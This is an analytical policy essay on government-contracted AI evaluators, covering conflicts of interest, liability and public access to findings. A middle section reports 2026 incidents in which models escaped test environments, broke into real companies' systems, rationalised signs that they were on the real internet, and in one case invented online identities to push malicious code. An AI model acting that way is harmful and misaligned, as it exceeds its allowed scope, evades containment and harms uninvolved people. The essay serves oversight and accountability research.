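The best evidence that such arrangements change findings comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and the plants normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked about half at random for a new system with four main changes:

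- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down a convenient number rather than measuring carelessly.

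Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop relative to the differences between plants, and most of it came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so their honesty evidently depended more on how they got the work and whether anyone checked it than on their character.

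A government contract for AI evaluation reproduces one part of this treatment, in that someone other than the company being examined chooses and pays the evaluator. Such contracts do not assign evaluators at random, and the known British ones neither provide for a second team to repeat a sample of the tests nor tie pay to accuracy. The experiment tested its changes together, so it cannot show that separate payment alone would have been enough.

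Separate payment may well not have been enough, because an auditor in the new system could presumably still hope to work for the same plant after the experiment, much as a contracted evaluator can hope to work for a developer. The repeated readings gave auditors a reason not to act on that hope by increasing d in the leniency condition.

Repeat checks would be harder for AI agencies than for pollution regulators. Technical staff can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a number in the same unit. An AI agency would have to rerun a sample of attempts on the same version of the model, or pay a second firm to attack it without seeing the first firm's results. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because for many dangerous abilities nobody knows the true answer to compare the report with. An agency could still plant a few faults in a test system and see whether the contractor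 reports them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when a company can choose its evaluator. Before the financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they sold, including bundles of risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, a bank could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many of the securities later collapsed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

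Those failures alone do not prove that payment was to blame, because the agencies also used poor models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An earlier change in who paid for ratings is better evidence. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

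A government contract stops developers from directly shopping for an evaluator, because the government chooses who runs its test. But where access to the model is voluntary, a developer can still cooperate faster with a lenient evaluator than with a strict one. An agency in a hurry may then come to prefer the lenient evaluator without considering whether its findings are correct.

The rating agencies also had a few large, repeat customers, so offending any one of them could lose an agency a lot of revenue. Frontier developers are in a similar position as customers of evaluation firms. But the agencies' ratings were public, and everyone who owned the securities could eventually see that the ratings had failed. A lenient evaluation that a ministry keeps confidential might never be exposed unless the danger it missed caused visible harm.

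### Recusal and bans on other work

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict stays out of the work, is the simplest remedy. Kalkar and colleagues would apply it to anyone who owns shares in the company being evaluated or whose immediate family does. Agencies could already require this in contracts. Recusal works well for one tester's shareholding but badly when the whole firm has the conflict, as Scale does because of Meta's stake in it. Friendships are also harder to define than shareholdings. Under its policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias", which is reasonable in a small field but leaves METR to judge its own people.

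A stricter rule, which Kalkar and colleagues argue for, would bar an evaluator from selling advice or repairs to a developer it evaluates. They apply the same reasoning as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops American accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit, because those services might be more lucrative than the audit. Such a rule would have stopped the Building Research Establishment from advising Celotex on how to pass its cladding test.

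In a government contract, the rule would prevent a firm from finding weaknesses in a model for the ministry and then charging the developer to fix them. If the rule covered help with selling a model as well as improving it, it would also rule out Accenture's current combination of roles at Anthropic. A firm could still sell the developer another evaluation. An agency that banned this too would lose some of the most experienced firms, because they gained their experience by testing models for developers.

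The European rules on independent experts require the Commission to review at least the past 12 months of contracts with AI providers. The leniency condition concerns work that the evaluator hopes to get, so a "cooling-off period" that begins when the evaluation ends would address this better. If the invented firm had to wait two years before working for the developer, and could then expect only £2 million of profit, leniency would be worth £200,000, which is less than the expected loss of £250,000 even with the same chance of detection.

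Under the American cooling-off rule for auditors, an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives took part in its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI might bar a lead tester from joining the developer for a year after the report. Such rules can deter people from public work, particularly when they could earn a developer's salary instead, and an employer may not always be able to enforce them. A long ban would be hard to justify for a junior tester who ran one part of a study.

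### Paying evaluators from a pool

Pooled funding breaks the link between a particular developer's money and a particular evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in system in which companies pay fees and a federal clearinghouse assigns auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that forces companies to pay in advance, because companies could leave a voluntary system. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to add money to keep operating.

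Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a fund administrator would choose among qualified evaluators by open competition or rotation. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not pick the replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work whatever the findings, with no bonus for finding more failures, which would guard against both leniency and excessive alarm.

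The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee its research and review the results. Air pollution is a good parallel to AI evaluation because industry and regulators both wanted findings that the other side could not easily dismiss.

When a government already pays for an evaluation out of taxes, the developer is not paying the evaluator, so a pool adds less than it would to an arrangement like Accenture's. Rotation would still help, because an evaluator would have less to gain from pleasing a developer or an agency that could not simply choose it again. The "protected reserve" in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would also help, by paying for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. An agency could set aside part of its evaluation budget for these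 tests without a new law, although it would need access to the model for the second team too.

Even under a mandatory pool, an evaluator can still hope for work from the developer the following year, unless the pool's rules forbid such work. Agencies would probably need to combine repeat tests with a cooling-off period for the firms that do their most sensitive work. They would also have to pay those firms more or offer them longer contracts, because the firms would be giving up some of their best-paying customers.

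## Who answers when an evaluator is wrong or causes harm

Repeat tests and cooling-off periods would make bad evaluations rarer but wouldn't prevent them all. An evaluator can report a wrong finding, leading a government to tolerate a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. It can also cause damage during a test, for example if the model breaks into the computers of an uninvolved company. The law treats these failures differently. The victim of a break-in can usually identify the event and the test that caused it. Someone harmed after a wrong finding has to show that the evaluator was careless, that an official relied on the report, and that a sound report would have led to a different decision.

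No court appears to have ruled on a wrong finding about a frontier model. Damage during testing, however, happened several times in 2026.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. In the worst case they obtained several hundred rows of live data from a database. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

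The incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when AISI hired it in 2024. Anthropic had commissioned these exercises, so they were not government evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

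Other developers had used Irregular too. OpenAI reported, in a post quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that its model had attacked a real website with the same name as an imaginary target in one exercise. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

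Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's reason for the delay: its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself.

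AISI had a similar incident in its own research environment. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

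| Test | Who commissioned it | Who made it public | Where the blame went | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in Irregular's exercises | Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | Anthropic blamed both companies | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and later agreed to an investigation by METR |
| Muse Spark, in Irregular's exercises | Meta | Meta, on 5 August | Meta blamed Irregular's set-up | Meta began an investigation and received a letter from the Senate |
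| Gemini, in Irregular's exercises | Google | Google, in September, after a press report | Irregular said the cause was the same set-up problem | Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew |
| Seven models, in AISI's exercises | AISI | AISI, in early August | AISI partly blamed its own design | AISI announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and a planned review by METR |

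The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment of its model and its rules for authorising weaker safeguards during tests. Meta had to answer to the Senate even though it had blamed its evaluator. If a government agency had commissioned the test, the letter would presumably have gone to that agency.

It was also hard to decide how much the evaluator was to blame. In July, Anthropic saw the incidents as more an operational failure than a fault in its models. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had interpreted signs of the real internet selectively, in ways that justified continuing. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The open connection was still a serious mistake, but the evaluator would have been wrong to accept all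 the blame in July.

### How Irregular and AISI explained themselves

Irregular gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a mid-August blog post that treats the break-ins as a single issue originating in one exercise. Engineers had chosen a company name they thought was fictional and, through "human oversight", missed that it matched a real web address. Irregular reported that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. It said it had disabled the exercise and ensured that the affected parties were notified. It added that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checking.

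Irregular's post omits the total number of incidents, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with other accounts. Anthropic had reported that its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, only one of which had the clashing name. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing the post, but Google had not yet commented publicly.

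In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. He added that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, did not name who was in charge of the fixes and offered no way to check whether the fixes had worked.

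AISI gave much more detail. It explained that it had left internet access open on purpose, so that the models could download tools, and had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Some of its instructions were faulty and led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution. It had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone. A general security alarm, rather than a monitor designed for the test, revealed the problem, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. The accompanying technical report runs to 35 pages, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

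On this evidence AISI, the public tester, explained itself better than Irregular, the private one, but their positions also differed. AISI was describing its own test and had found no real-world harm. Irregular had at least four customers with secrets to protect, and the models in its exercises had entered the systems of companies that might sue. Other organizations don't fit the same pattern, since Anthropic, a private company, published dates and counts and corrected its own conclusions, while CAISI, a public body, no longer publishes its reports.

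There are also fewer cases here than the headlines suggest, because only two testers are involved, the private evaluator Irregular and AISI. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. More developers have since made disclosures, but they all used Irregular.

The published rates cannot settle the matter either, because they cover different sets of runs. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was ten in 122, or about one in 12, but it counted only runs of the faulty exercise. That difference in counting makes the nearly 2,000-fold gap between the rates misleading. A fair comparison would need the number of times each of Irregular's faulty exercises ran, which Irregular has not published.

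### What the agency can recover

If a contracted evaluator gets a finding wrong, the agency can claim for breach of contract. The agency must show that the firm's work fell below the standard in the contract, because even a careful test can miss something. Showing this would be especially hard if the agency had supervised the work closely, as AISI did with Pattern Labs.

Contract damages generally compensate the buyer for its own loss. For Faculty's survey of attacks, that loss might be the wasted fee and the cost of a second survey. If criminals used a method the survey missed, most of the loss would fall on their victims, who have no contract with Faculty.

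Contracts usually limit the claim as well. The AI Safety Institute's *Order Form* (2024) for that survey takes its limit from the government's Core Terms. The Crown Commercial Service's usual wording sets the annual limit at the greater of £5 million or 150 percent of the year's charges. If that wording applied, the limit would be £5 million, because 150 percent of Faculty's charges is about £448,000. That is a large loss for a small evaluator but very little compared with the damage from a major cyber-attack. Such limits normally don't protect a supplier that commits fraud.

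The United States has a stronger remedy for dishonesty. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees who know of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15 and 30 percent of the proceeds. This could matter a great deal in evaluation, because a tester at the firm may be the only person who knows that it ran 12 attempts but reported 20. The Act does not cover an honest mistake, such as setting a token budget that turned out to be too small.

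### Claims by people outside the contract

People who have no contract with the evaluator generally have to sue for negligence, and must first persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. English courts have been cautious about finding one. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a ship classification society, a private body that inspects vessels, let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. The ship sank, and the owners of the cargo sued the society. The House of Lords rejected their claim by four votes to one, partly because the shipowner was already responsible for the cargo, and partly because the society worked for the safety of everyone at sea and might become defensive if it feared such lawsuits.

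Physical injury can change the outcome of a negligence claim. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. By analogy, a person injured after a careless AI evaluation would have a better claim than a company that lost money. The analogy is imperfect because the inspector directly allowed a particular aircraft to fly, while an AI evaluator normally advises an official who makes the decision.

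Bystanders harmed during a test have a simpler case, because no official's decision comes between the test and the damage. They still have to find out what happened and decide whom to sue. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that neither Irregular nor the three developers then known to be affected would say whether any victim was considering legal action.

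Who pays damages also depends on who employs the tester. Since 1947 people have been able to sue the British government for negligence by its staff, so anyone harmed by the negligence of AISI's own testers could sue its parent ministry. But a body that hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence, so a government that outsources a test may also move much of the legal risk to a firm with less money.

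### The PIP breast implants

A long-running dispute over breast implants shows what can happen when a certifier misses a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so many of the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

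PIP had hired and paid TÜV Rheinland, so the firm was not a government contractor, but it had a public role. EU law required an outside body to assess the manufacturer, and Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland for such work. A licensed IVO paid by a developer would be in a similar position.

TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's product design and quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never tested the implants or inspected the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties had been.

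The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that the law on certification was meant to protect patients, but that national law would determine whether a patient could claim damages from a careless certifier.

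German and French courts then reached different conclusions. The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, although in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had ordered TÜV Rheinland in January 2017 to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women, a provisional €3,000 each, and the company appealed. In a separate French case, an appeal court had cleared the company in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, because even a quick look at PIP's purchases would have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the implants it made. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

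The EU court's rule applies fairly easily to AI. An evaluator need not assume that a developer has supplied a different model from the one it will release, but if the evaluator sees the wrong version in the logs, it should find out why before it reports. The French litigation also shows that courts can be slow. The Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud came to light, and by then the EU had made surprise inspections compulsory and required certifiers to carry liability insurance.

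### Defences for American government contractors

American contractors have two main defences against lawsuits over harm caused by their government work. The older comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had done only what it was told.

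The other defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned after a crash because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that the manufacturer knew about and the government did not.

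Two decisions in 2026 limited these defences. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre for the government, had made detainees clean the common areas without pay, and a former detainee, Alejandro Menocal, sued. The company argued that *Yearsley* gave it a share of the government's immunity. The trial judge found that GEO had developed the work rules itself and that its government contract did not require them. On 25 February, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected GEO's claim to immunity in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, holding that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. A contractor that loses the argument early must therefore usually go through the trial before it can appeal.

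The second decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, came on 22 April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan sued the contractor that had employed the bomber. The Court voted six to three to let the suit proceed. It read *Boyle* as protecting contractors for what the government directed them to do, but Fluor had allegedly failed to supervise the bomber as instructed. The dissenters feared that such cases would force the disclosure of sensitive documents. That would be an equally serious problem in a lawsuit about a secret weapons test.

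Under these rulings, a contracted evaluator has less protection the more discretion it has. A firm that ran an agency's test exactly as specified could rely on *Yearsley* if the test was too easy, but probably not if it had chosen the tasks and tools itself. If an agency ordered open internet access, which AISI chose to have, a contractor could argue that the government had authorised the connection, but it could hardly argue that the government had authorised an attack on a stranger.

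In *Menocal*, the Court repeated the old rule that the government's immunity does not extend to those who act in its name. So even if a contract passes on the state's authority, the contractor may still have to answer in court for its own conduct.

### The proposal to protect licensed evaluators

Congress could change these rules for AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, would license IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, with CAISI as the main licensing body. It would also shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. An unlicensed firm working for an agency would still depend on its contract and the ordinary defences for protection.

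Supporters of the liability shield argue that firms will not evaluate models if they cannot get insurance. An evaluator might earn a few hundred thousand dollars from a report and face a claim for billions if the model later helped someone attack a power grid. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been hardly any. Developers could also sue over an alarming report that delayed a product. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small nonprofit, and the fear of one could lead it to tone down a warning.

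But firms have entered the market without this protection, as the competition for Rethink Priorities' AISI contract and the investment in Irregular show. They may expect never to face a claim over a catastrophe, or they may have too little money to be worth suing, so their entry does not prove that they could insure against one.

The objection to the shield is that wilful misconduct is very hard to prove. An evaluator that forgot to check for an open internet connection, or ignored an obvious sign that it had the wrong model, would probably be protected from lawsuits. In the leniency condition, the shield lowers L, the evaluator's loss if somebody detects a lenient report. CAISI could still withdraw a licence, but that would not compensate anyone. TÜV Rheinland would have stood a good chance of escaping liability under such a rule, because the French courts found it negligent and PIP had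 deceived it too.

Congress could protect evaluators more narrowly by barring developers from suing over honest findings while letting injured members of the public sue for negligence. It could also limit an evaluator's liability to the insurance it is required to carry, as it did for sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology in 2002.

Third, the government could take the contractor's place in court. Congress did this in 1984 for companies that had helped test atomic weapons, so people who blamed the tests for their cancers had to sue the United States instead. But the government has its own defence for policy decisions, and courts used it to dismiss the claims. Many of those people had no remedy until Congress created a compensation fund in 1990.

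## What the public can learn about contracted evaluations

Anyone who wants to sue or criticise an evaluator first needs to know that a contract exists, what its terms are, how the evaluator ran the test, and what it found. The public can often learn that a contract exists and sometimes what its terms are, but can seldom learn all four things about the same evaluation.

### What governments and contractors have published

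On 18 January 2024 DSIT hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that applies AI to biology, to write tests for AISI. According to DSIT (2024), the work cost £235,084, and DSIT held no competition because it believed only FutureHouse could do it. The contract's title is just its price, "235084", and its one-sentence description says that AISI needed "Tool-enabled bio evals to assist with AI Research". A reader can't tell from this which tools or models the tests involved, or whether AISI planned to publish anything.

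A later tender is more informative. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, listed on the tender-notice site Stotles, mentions help calibrating automated graders (software that marks a model's answers), support for a study of how much a model helps people, and tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. The full details are on a separate procurement portal.

The table shows what is public about five pieces of work, with Scale's unpaid partnership included for comparison.

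| Work | That it exists | Its terms | How the test works | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse for AISI, 2024 | Award notice | Price and reason for no competition | One phrase | The notice mentions no report |
| Faculty for AISI, 2024 | Award notice | Order form, without the names of those in charge | Outline of the task | AISI receives the results |
| SpecterOps for AISI | AISI's thanks, quoted in the firm's brochure | Not in the brochure | AISI has described ranges of this kind | AISI has published scores on such ranges |
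| FAR.AI's group for the AI Office | Tender notice and FAR.AI's announcement | Tasks listed in the notice | Tests are private to the Commission | The Commission receives the results |
| Scale with CAISI, 2026 | Scale's announcement | A research agreement without payment | 600 questions, about 30 models | The best model got about 67 percent right |

Much of what the public can learn about contracted evaluations comes from the contractors' own publicity, and a firm has much more reason to advertise a prestigious customer than a test that went badly.

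AISI publishes more findings than CAISI does, but it chooses which ones. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it promised to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its list of posts includes reports on individual models, such as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes its first public analysis of trends, which drew on two years of testing. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarised the results for more than 30 models. Testers could still get past every model's safeguards, but doing so took 40 times longer than two years earlier. That figure depends on who attacked the models and how much practice they had, so it matters whether AISI's staff or a contractor's did the work.

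CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center has since stopped publishing its reports. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared within a week. The department and the White House did not immediately explain why, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. CAISI also helps the General Services Administration assess the AI models that federal agencies can try on the administration's platform. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a spokesman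 did not respond when asked whether the assessments would be public.

### Asking the British government

Since February 2025 the Procurement Act 2023 has required British public bodies to publish most new contracts worth more than £5 million, with sensitive commercial information removed, but nearly all of AISI's known contracts are far smaller. People can request unpublished information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which normally gives a public body 20 working days to answer.

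The Act doesn't apply to private evaluators directly, but it covers information that someone else holds on a public body's behalf. A contractor's logs may therefore be covered even if they never leave its computers, though probably not if the contract lets the firm keep them purely for its own purposes.

A public body can refuse a request if disclosure would be likely to harm commercial interests, including the contractor's or the developer's, or if secrecy is necessary to safeguard national security. In both cases it must still weigh the public interest in disclosure. This requirement does not apply to information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, which would cover any test that AISI ran with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A separate exemption protects information that a developer supplied in confidence, and another can protect unfinished research that will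 lead to a publication.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints about refusals, has backed DSIT on the commercial and security exemptions in cases that did not involve AISI. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) concerns ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. DSIT had released some information, and the ICO found that it was entitled to withhold the rest. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), about the 2024 general election, DSIT had cited national security. The complaint failed, but DSIT released part of the information during the ICO's investigation, so even an unsuccessful complaint can lead to some disclosure.

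Disputes about security can extend even to the titles of reports. A judgment on Open Court Data describes a man's appeal against the Home Office's refusal to release some reports. He argued that the government had already made some of their titles public. The Commissioner defended the refusal but conceded on some of the titles.

In one known request, from September 2024, someone asked how AISI was choosing guests for a safety conference in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and explained the criteria and the rules on travel expenses, but withheld the guests' names as personal data. A request for an evaluation would be much harder to answer, because a developer, a contractor and perhaps an intelligence agency could all object.

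Broad freedom of information requests often fail because a government department can refuse, on cost grounds, any that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. One public body refused on these grounds when a requester asked for every agreement it had ever made with a list of companies that included Faculty and Anthropic. A narrow question can work better. When the consultancy Valliance asked what had come of the government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the technology department admitted that it had not held any trials under it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

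Requesters also have to work out which department to ask. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, but DSIT signed the earlier contracts and may still hold some of the documents.

### Asking the American government

The American Freedom of Information Act applies to records that a federal agency has created or obtained and controls. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study that the Food and Drug Administration was relying on. The Supreme Court ruled against them, seven to two, because the private researchers had kept the data and the government had never used its right to obtain it.

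A federal appeals court reached a different result in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a case over a contractor's survey data on smoking. The court treated the data as the department's own records because the department had ordered it, planned to take possession of it and restricted what the contractor could do with it. An agency can therefore widen or narrow the public's rights through how it drafts an evaluation contract. If the agency never takes the evaluation logs and leaves the firm free to use them, the logs probably stay private under *Forsham*.

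Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside parties. Lower courts used to ask whether disclosure would probably cause the owner substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

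A developer can easily meet that standard by keeping its safety documents private and getting CAISI to promise confidentiality. A 2016 amendment separately requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, but lower courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. In 2024, NIST would not release its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

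Hiring a contractor could even make a finding easier to withhold. Exemption 4 covers confidential information obtained from outside the government, so it fits analysis by CAISI's own staff poorly unless the analysis repeats what a developer supplied. It could fit a contractor's report better, because the report comes from outside and the firm may customarily keep such reports private. Under cooperative research agreements such as Scale's, federal law also lets an agency withhold some commercially valuable results for up to five years. A separate exemption for properly classified records would apply to much of the testing under Executive Order 14409.

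Some groups have begun requesting records anyway. ADF (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, asked NIST in March 2025 for messages between the US AI Safety Institute and members of its consortium containing words such as "misinformation". Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the full text of the government's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). An official had said the framework was finished by 1 August 2026, but the group still had to request a copy. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is following its own procedure.

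### Asking the European Commission

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. This right would cover a report that FAR.AI's group delivers to the AI Office, but it would cover the group's internal logs only if the office obtained them.

The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. The second rule could matter a great deal because the AI Office commissions tests to enforce the AI Act. In competition and state-aid cases, the EU's courts have let the Commission presume that the whole file is confidential, without examining each document. No court appears to have decided whether the same presumption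 covers files under the AI Act. If it does, a contractor's evaluation could be hardest to obtain while the Commission is using it against a company.

The public can learn about the contracts more easily than about their results. The European Commission's notice for the six lots contains no plan to publish the results. A person whose request for documents fails can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

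### Reasons for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is necessary. It keeps tests out of training data. It also makes results harder to manipulate, which is AISI's reason for keeping details of its methods confidential. Some results are dangerous to publish, because a full record of how a tester got a model to explain a step in making a weapon would help others do the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, presents the developers' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report covers assessments that developers arrange, but developers have the same secrets to protect from a government's contractor. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Assessors would have to sign confidentiality agreements and prove that they can keep information safe before receiving it. The Forum warns that detailed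 documentation of safeguards could help people defeat them.

A developer can show more to an evaluator it trusts to keep secrets. Where access is voluntary, an agency that published too much might get less of it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But the refusal raised fears of protectionism among American developers, so it may have had nothing to do with confidentiality.

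The Forum also provides good evidence that secrecy makes flaws in evaluations harder to find. By its account, people who repeat a test often find mistakes in the original work, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. To find these problems, they may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, and confidentiality keeps all three from outsiders.

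These reasons justify hiding test questions and dangerous answers, and sometimes a finding. They are much weaker reasons to hide a contract's existence, its price, its conflict-of-interest rules or the evaluator's other clients, because none of that would help a model cheat or an attacker build anything. Some of the reasons also stop applying with time. For example, once every new model passes a test and evaluators have stopped using it, letting models train on it does little harm, although publishing a biological test may still be dangerous.

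### Different reports for different readers

Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, propose a way to share findings without publishing everything. Their scheme has five tiers, each for particular readers. It is designed for licensed IVOs, but an agency could adapt it to its contractors.

Suppose a ministry hires a firm to find out whether a model helps people who have basic laboratory training plan work on a dangerous virus. The firm recruits 60 volunteers and gives half the model and the other half only a search engine. Experts judge that nine of the 30 people with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with three of the 30 without it.

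| Tier | Who receives it | What they would get in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The developer and the body that oversees evaluators; a regulator or court if the developer must fix something | Every plan, the prompts that got past the model's refusals, and the experts' marks |
| Case-specific findings | Arbitrators, or other evaluators reviewing a dispute | If the developer says the marking was too generous, the disputed plans and the marking guide |
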